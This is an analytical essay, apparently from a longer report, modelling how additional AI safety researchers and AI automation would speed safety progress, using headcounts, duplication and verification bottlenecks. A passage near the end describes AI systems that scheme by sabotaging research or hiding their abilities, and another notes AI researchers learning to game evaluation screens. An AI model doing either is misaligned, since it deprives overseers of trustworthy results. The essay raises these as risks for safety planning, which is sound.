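Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions whose answers can't be scored automatically. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the researchers who wrote the papers to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Copies that all fail for the same reason would not get further as a team, so λ could be close to zero for questions like these until the agents improve. Two papers are a small sample, and the study did not vary the number of agents. Repeating it with larger teams would show whether adding agents helps, but the graders would have more work to read, and their time might become the limit.

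## Estimating what more safety researchers would add

Nobody has changed the size of the AI safety field and measured the effect on its progress, as experimenters have done with teams of AI agents. So any estimate must combine a count of existing researchers with values of λ from other fields. It also needs assumptions about how much of the work must happen in sequence, who will train the newcomers and how much of the research AI will do.

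### The number of safety researchers

*What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* gives the newest first-hand estimates, with about 600 full-time-equivalent posts in technical safety research in 2025 and about 500 in other safety work, such as policy and advocacy. In 2022 the same author estimated 400 for both together. For the 2025 count, the author searched for safety organisations and used their staff pages and publications to estimate how many people at each worked on safety. The technical list has 70 entries, ranging from the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 posts, to several people working alone.

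The list leaves out many people who do similar work but call it something else. The author suspects that safety research in universities has grown faster than the newer safety organisations. Many Chinese groups are missing, and the figures for the big AI companies look low, with 40 posts for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI. A staff member at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley counted about 18 technical researchers there, while the list has 10. The list also overcounts in places, because it includes people who run training programmes and shared offices, and one organisation appears twice.

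People on short training programmes are hard to classify. Safety fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. If each fellow worked full-time for three months, they would contribute 500 to 625 researcher-years, about as much as the 600 posts provide in a year. Most of it would be junior work under supervision.

The list implies that the number of technical jobs has grown by 21 per cent a year since 2010, which would bring the total to about 725 by the autumn of 2026. Actual growth was probably faster, because the list uses each organisation's current staff count for every year since it was founded, which makes the early field look too big.

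One argument for a much larger base starts from the roughly 90,000 academics who were researching AI around 2020. Most of them were making AI more capable, but some of that work also makes present systems safer. For example, an image classifier that copes with noise is both more useful and less dangerous. Some safety work on present systems will also help make more advanced ones safer. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of academic effort goes into capabilities and 10 per cent into the safety of present systems. Suppose also that a tenth of the capability work improves safety, and that half of all this safety work carries over to advanced AI. The share of academic effort relevant to advanced AI safety is then (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1) × 0.5, or 9.5 per cent, which is 8,550 people. If each contributes 80 per cent less than a dedicated safety researcher, they are equivalent to 1,710 dedicated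 researchers.

Sceptics reply that the core problems need people who are trying to solve them, so the discount should be much steeper. With a 98 per cent discount, the same academics would count as only about 170 dedicated researchers. One safety researcher judged that dedicated people did about 70 per cent of the field's work by value, which would make the field equivalent to about 860 dedicated researchers today. The table shows how the effect of adding 600 dedicated researchers depends on the base, with λ at 0.5.

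| Who is already in the field | Base | Speed after adding 600 | Gain from one hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 600 posts alone | 600 | 1.41× | 0.083% |
| Others do 30 per cent of the work | 860 | 1.30× | 0.058% |
| The count misses half the field | 1,200 | 1.22× | 0.042% |
| Academics at an 80 per cent discount | 2,310 | 1.12× | 0.022% |

The same 600 recruits speed the field up by 41 per cent in the top row and by 12 per cent in the bottom row. The bottom row probably overstates the crowding, because an academic who improves a general method rarely makes a discovery that a safety researcher would otherwise have made, and may save that researcher months of work. In the idea production function, this help belongs mostly in A, the existing level of progress, rather than in S, the effort that people can duplicate. The examples below therefore use a base of 600.

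### Published estimates for safety research

The published figures for safety research are all estimates rather than measurements. The easiest to use comes from a commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, who guessed that each doubling of cumulative effort removes 5 to 10 per cent of the remaining risk. A field that has grown by 21 per cent a year to reach 600 people has done about 3,100 researcher-years of work. Another five years would bring the total to 6,100 with 600 people, or 9,100 with 1,200. The extra 600 people would add a little over half a doubling, which by that guess would remove another 3 to 6 per cent of the remaining risk.

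With duplication at λ = 0.5, 1,200 people would do the work of about 850, and the gain would be 1.4 to 2.8 per cent. Both ranges start from one person's assumption, so they are useful mainly for comparing hiring plans.

The training programme MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They described a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones, which made organisations extremely selective and kept promising candidates out. This suggests that another senior researcher is currently worth much more than another junior one, but it doesn't show how much either would speed up the field.

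Funders' statements are mostly about their own capacity. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety, and some funders report missing good opportunities because nobody has time to assess them. That is a reason to hire more grantmakers, but it doesn't show how much each funded researcher achieves. For that, formal models such as Gan's rely on assumptions about how productive safety research is.

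### A worked example from 600 researchers

Suppose 600 researchers would solve some safety problem in ten years. Every input in this example except the headcount is illustrative. If λ is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 1.19, 1.41 or 1.68, respectively. Having ten times as many researchers multiplies it by 1.8, 3.2 or 5.6.

At λ = 0.5, one average hire raises the rate by about 0.08 per cent. Over ten years, this brings the solution forward by three days. The hire's decade of work therefore saves each of the field's 600 members three days, or 1,800 days of work in total. Researchers differ so much that few hires will be close to the average.

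Next, suppose that four of the ten years consist of serial steps, so that hiring speeds up only the other six. With F serial years and n times the staff, the time needed is

F + (10 − F)/n^λ

With four serial years and λ at 0.5, doubling the staff brings the total time to 4 + 6/1.41, or 8.2 years, and a tenfold increase brings it to 5.9 years. The table varies the number of serial years and keeps λ at 0.5.

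| Serial years out of ten | Years needed with 1,200 people | Years needed with 6,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 9.4 | 8.6 |

The value of λ matters too. With four serial years, the work takes 9.0 years with double the staff if λ is 0.25 and 7.6 if it is 0.75, while with ten times the staff it takes 7.4 and 5.1. So for a tenfold expansion, misjudging the serial steps can be a bigger mistake than misjudging λ. If the problem resembles the conceptual work that Soares describes, the bottom rows apply, and even 6,000 people would save less than three years.

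Shortening a serial step can save as much time as hiring many more people. If someone cut the four serial years to three, the original 600 people would finish in nine years. Finishing that soon through hiring alone would take another 264 people at λ = 0.5.

These figures count some serial work twice. Economists estimated λ from the records of whole fields, where people also had to wait for each other's results, so a λ of 0.5 already reflects some of that work. A long floor therefore fits better with a λ towards the top of the range. With four serial years and a λ of 0.75, the doubled field needs 7.6 years, fairly close to the 7.1 years it needs with a λ of 0.5 and no floor.

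Mentoring delays the benefit further. In the earlier example, each newcomer does half as much as an experienced researcher and takes up a fifth of a colleague's time. If training lasts two years, a field of 600 that doubles overnight does the work of only 780 people for those two years. If the serial steps are spread evenly through the project, it takes about 8.5 years instead of 8.2. The delay is under three months because the newcomers are fully trained for most of the project. If the deadline were two years away, the field would do the work of only 780 people the whole time.

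An overnight tenfold rise is impossible on these assumptions. Each experienced researcher would have nine newcomers to mentor, which would take 180 per cent of their time. If experienced people spend at most half their time on mentoring, each can take 2.5 newcomers, so the field can grow from 600 to 2,100 in two years and reach 6,000 in four. The ten-year problem would then take 6.7 years instead of 5.9.

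Growing at 21 per cent a year, the field would double in about three and a half years anyway. A funder who pays to double it immediately therefore puts its growth about three and a half years ahead, unless the new posts also raise the growth rate afterwards.

### When AI does part of the research

All these figures rest on the assumption that only people do research. AI agents already write code and run experiments, so a recruiter needs to know whether these agents make an additional person more or less valuable. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

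The October 2026 paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts numbers on these. With unlimited computing power, research capacity has the ceiling given earlier:

L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

As before, L is human labour, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is the ease of substituting one task for another. If α and σ are both 0.5, people move from the automated half of the tasks to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. The abundant AI work partly makes up for the shortage of human work, which doubles capacity again, so the limit is 4L.

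With 600 researchers the limit is 2,400 researchers' worth of work, and with 1,200 it is 4,800. Doubling the number of researchers still doubles capacity and, at λ = 0.5, speeds up progress by 41 per cent. Each hire also adds more progress in absolute terms, because four times the capacity makes the field twice as fast. A hire who raises that faster pace by 0.08 per cent adds 0.17 per cent of the pace without AI.

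The factor of four depends heavily on σ. The paper's main value of 0.61 gives a limit of 5.9L, and its range of 0 to 0.83 gives limits from 2L to 59L. Doubling the number of people doubles the limit whatever the value of σ. The paper's values come mostly from models of the wider economy, and nobody has estimated σ for safety research.

Computing power is not unlimited, though. If AI supplies labour equivalent to X researchers and σ is 0.5, research capacity is

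1/(α²/X + (1−α)²/L)

This holds until α reaches X/(L+X). Beyond this, AI can do so many kinds of task that its labour is spread thinly over them, and people go back to working on them too. Capacity is then L + X, and one more person adds only as much as one more unit of AI labour. The table assumes that AI does the work of 5,400 researchers and that λ is again 0.5.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Capacity with 600 people | Capacity with 1,200 people | Speed-up from doubling the people |
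|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 1,200 | 1.41× |
| 50% | 2,160 | 3,927 | 1.35× |
| 80% | 5,400 | 6,585 | 1.10× |
| 90% or more | 6,000 | 6,600 | 1.05× |

A recruiter who expects AI to do half of safety research should therefore value doubling the staff almost as highly as before. A recruiter who expects AI to do nine-tenths of it should value the doubling about an eighth as highly as before, unless computing power becomes so plentiful that only the human tasks limit progress.

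The automated share could move quickly from one row to another. The paper estimates this share from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. Its central estimate is that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do, with a wide range of 30 to 73 per cent. One doubling would therefore raise an automated share of 50 per cent to 80 per cent, and the horizon has recently doubled about every four months.

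The same calibration suggests that human labour may matter less over time. In 80 per cent of its simulations, the supply of AI labour grows too slowly to keep up with the growing range of tasks that AI can do. AI labour then becomes the scarce input, and the gain from doubling the number of human researchers shrinks towards zero. However, these simulations concern research on AI capabilities and leave out the computing power that experiments need. METR also measured its horizons on software and research tasks with clear success criteria, which much of safety research lacks. If a system completes a task only half the time, someone also has to check which attempts succeeded.

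### Checking as the scarce human task

Suppose a research project takes one person four weeks, and checking the result takes a colleague one week. If people do all the work and their results are all sound, 600 people can complete and check 120 projects a week. If AI does the projects at negligible cost, the 600 people can spend all their time checking and get through 600 results a week. This is the human-labour limit again, with α at 0.8 and no substitution between tasks. Doubling the number of checkers would double the number of results approved.

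If only a quarter of the AI's results are sound, people have to check an average of four to find a sound one. Output falls to 150 sound results a week, barely more than people produced alone. The quality of the AI's results therefore matters as much as the number of people checking them.

Making papers easier to produce may also lower that quality. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models a journal where researchers know how good their own work is but the editor sees only its scope. When ambitious papers take a lot of effort to produce, weaker researchers seldom attempt them, so the editor can infer something about quality from scope. As AI reduces that effort, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones. The editor has to demand even broader papers to tell them apart, and broader papers take longer to review. Reviewers also spend more of their attention on weak work, and because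 they volunteer in order to contribute to science, they offer less of their time.

Past a certain point, making papers easier to produce stops increasing the amount of verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. It never reduces verified knowledge when the editor can see quality directly. Achim also cites signs of pressure on real journals. Elsevier's submissions rose by about 20 per cent in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and in one large submission system, reviewers accepted 22 per cent of invitations in 2024, down from 43 per cent in 2018.

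This is a theory of peer review, and a safety team inside a company can check work more easily than a journal can. Managers can read an AI agent's logs, rerun its experiments and pay people to check its work. The theory fits funding and mentorship better, where a few dozen grantmakers and a few hundred mentors read applications from thousands of strangers. AI makes a polished research proposal much easier to write, so polish is now weaker evidence that the applicant can do the research.

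Some kinds of research are also harder to check than others. In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes work with a numerical score, ordinary empirical science, and conceptual research. A score settles most disputes about the first kind. In empirical science, people can test an interpretation by making a prediction and running another experiment. In conceptual research, which includes threat models, overall safety strategies and theories of agency, people can only think and argue, and humans have a poor record of reaching agreement that way.

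Carlsmith is therefore more optimistic about automating empirical alignment work than conceptual work, since good evaluation makes a task much easier to automate. He adds that it is not yet clear whether conceptual work will be much harder to automate in practice, and that it could even be easier, because feedback on it need not wait for experiments. In the experiments, agents did well on alignment tasks with a score but made little headway on open-ended questions, which fits his concern. If conceptual work does prove harder to automate, it will be among the last tasks people still do. But adding people also seems to help least with checking this work, so the human labour in the formula has to come from people with the right expertise. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of average online workers could assess a new result in string theory, even if they divided the job into small pieces and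 heard AI systems argue both sides.

His main answer is to use automated empirical research to find better ways of checking everything else. Large numbers of AI researchers could test methods in which AI systems help people judge difficult work, and could study how a system that behaves well on checkable tasks behaves on uncheckable ones. If this succeeds, human judgment will limit progress less. He also points out that people could inspect results while automated research continues, and intervene only if they find a problem, instead of approving each result before the next begins. The weekly arithmetic above would then overstate the bottleneck, but some later work would be based on results that turn out to be wrong.

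People would be needed for longer if AI systems were scheming, meaning deliberately seeking power that their developers don't want them to have. Such a system might sabotage its research or hide how well it could do the research. Its past good behaviour would then be no evidence about its next result, so people would have to judge the result itself. Carlsmith thinks this might be feasible for empirical work, but he is much less hopeful about conceptual work and would first look for another plan.

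He also describes work for people to do before alignment research is automated. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent research for AI to learn from, and few experts who can provide more or give feedback. People also have to build the tools and training tasks that make a system good at alignment research. If a company trains a system on an expert's judgments, every copy of the system can use them, so someone doing this work could contribute far more than one researcher's share of the total. The benefit depends on doing the work before automated research on AI capabilities speeds up.

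### Which hires each assumption favours

If duplication is the main limit, the field should hire people who bring new directions. The 2025 list has about 122 posts at interpretability groups and eight in agent foundations, which studies the theory of goal-directed reasoning. With λ at 0.5 in each area, ten more people would speed up interpretability by 4 per cent and agent foundations by 50 per cent. The ten would do more good in interpretability only if the same percentage speed-up were worth more than twelve times as much there as in agent foundations. That is quite possible, since an area may be small because people have tried it and found little. The calculation also assumes that all interpretability researchers work on the same questions, so it understates what someone with a new approach to interpretability would add.

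If checking is the main limit, the best hire may be someone who designs evaluations. In the earlier example, 600 people found 150 sound results a week because three-quarters of the AI's output was flawed. An automatic screen that removed half of the flawed results and none of the sound ones would raise this to 240 a week. Without the screen, the team would need another 360 checkers to reach that number. But a bad screen could do great harm, because AI researchers would learn to produce whatever passed it. Evaluation design therefore needs people who will keep looking for flaws in their own tests.

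When experienced staff are scarce, a senior researcher can add more by supervising newcomers than by working alone. Suppose one spends half the week on research and the other half training 2.5 newcomers, who each do half as much as an experienced researcher. Together they do the work of 1.75 experienced researchers during the training and 3.5 afterwards, compared with one if the senior researcher works alone. This holds only if the newcomers could not have found supervision elsewhere, which is the situation employers described in the MATS interviews.

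A supervisor who moves between safety organisations may help the new employer but adds little to the field. Employers report what limits their own organisation, so their answers don't distinguish a field-wide shortage from competition for the same few people. Recruiting experienced research managers from other scientific fields would relieve both, and a good manager doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher.

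Adding people to existing projects is the best choice if there is a backlog of useful experiments that neither current staff nor AI can clear. Large AI companies described this situation in *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), which draws on 31 interviews. They wanted "Iterators", strong experimentalists with a background in machine learning. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff also wanted "Amplifiers", who are good at managing people and communicating.

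The demand for extra hands is the most exposed to automation, because agents are best at running well-defined experiments. By the end of 2025, the people MATS interviewed were already saying that AI had raised the standard for junior recruits. Someone who begins two years of training today to run such experiments may finish after AI has taken over most of them. The training would keep its value if it taught the person to recognise a bad experiment, since people would still need that skill to check the AI's work.
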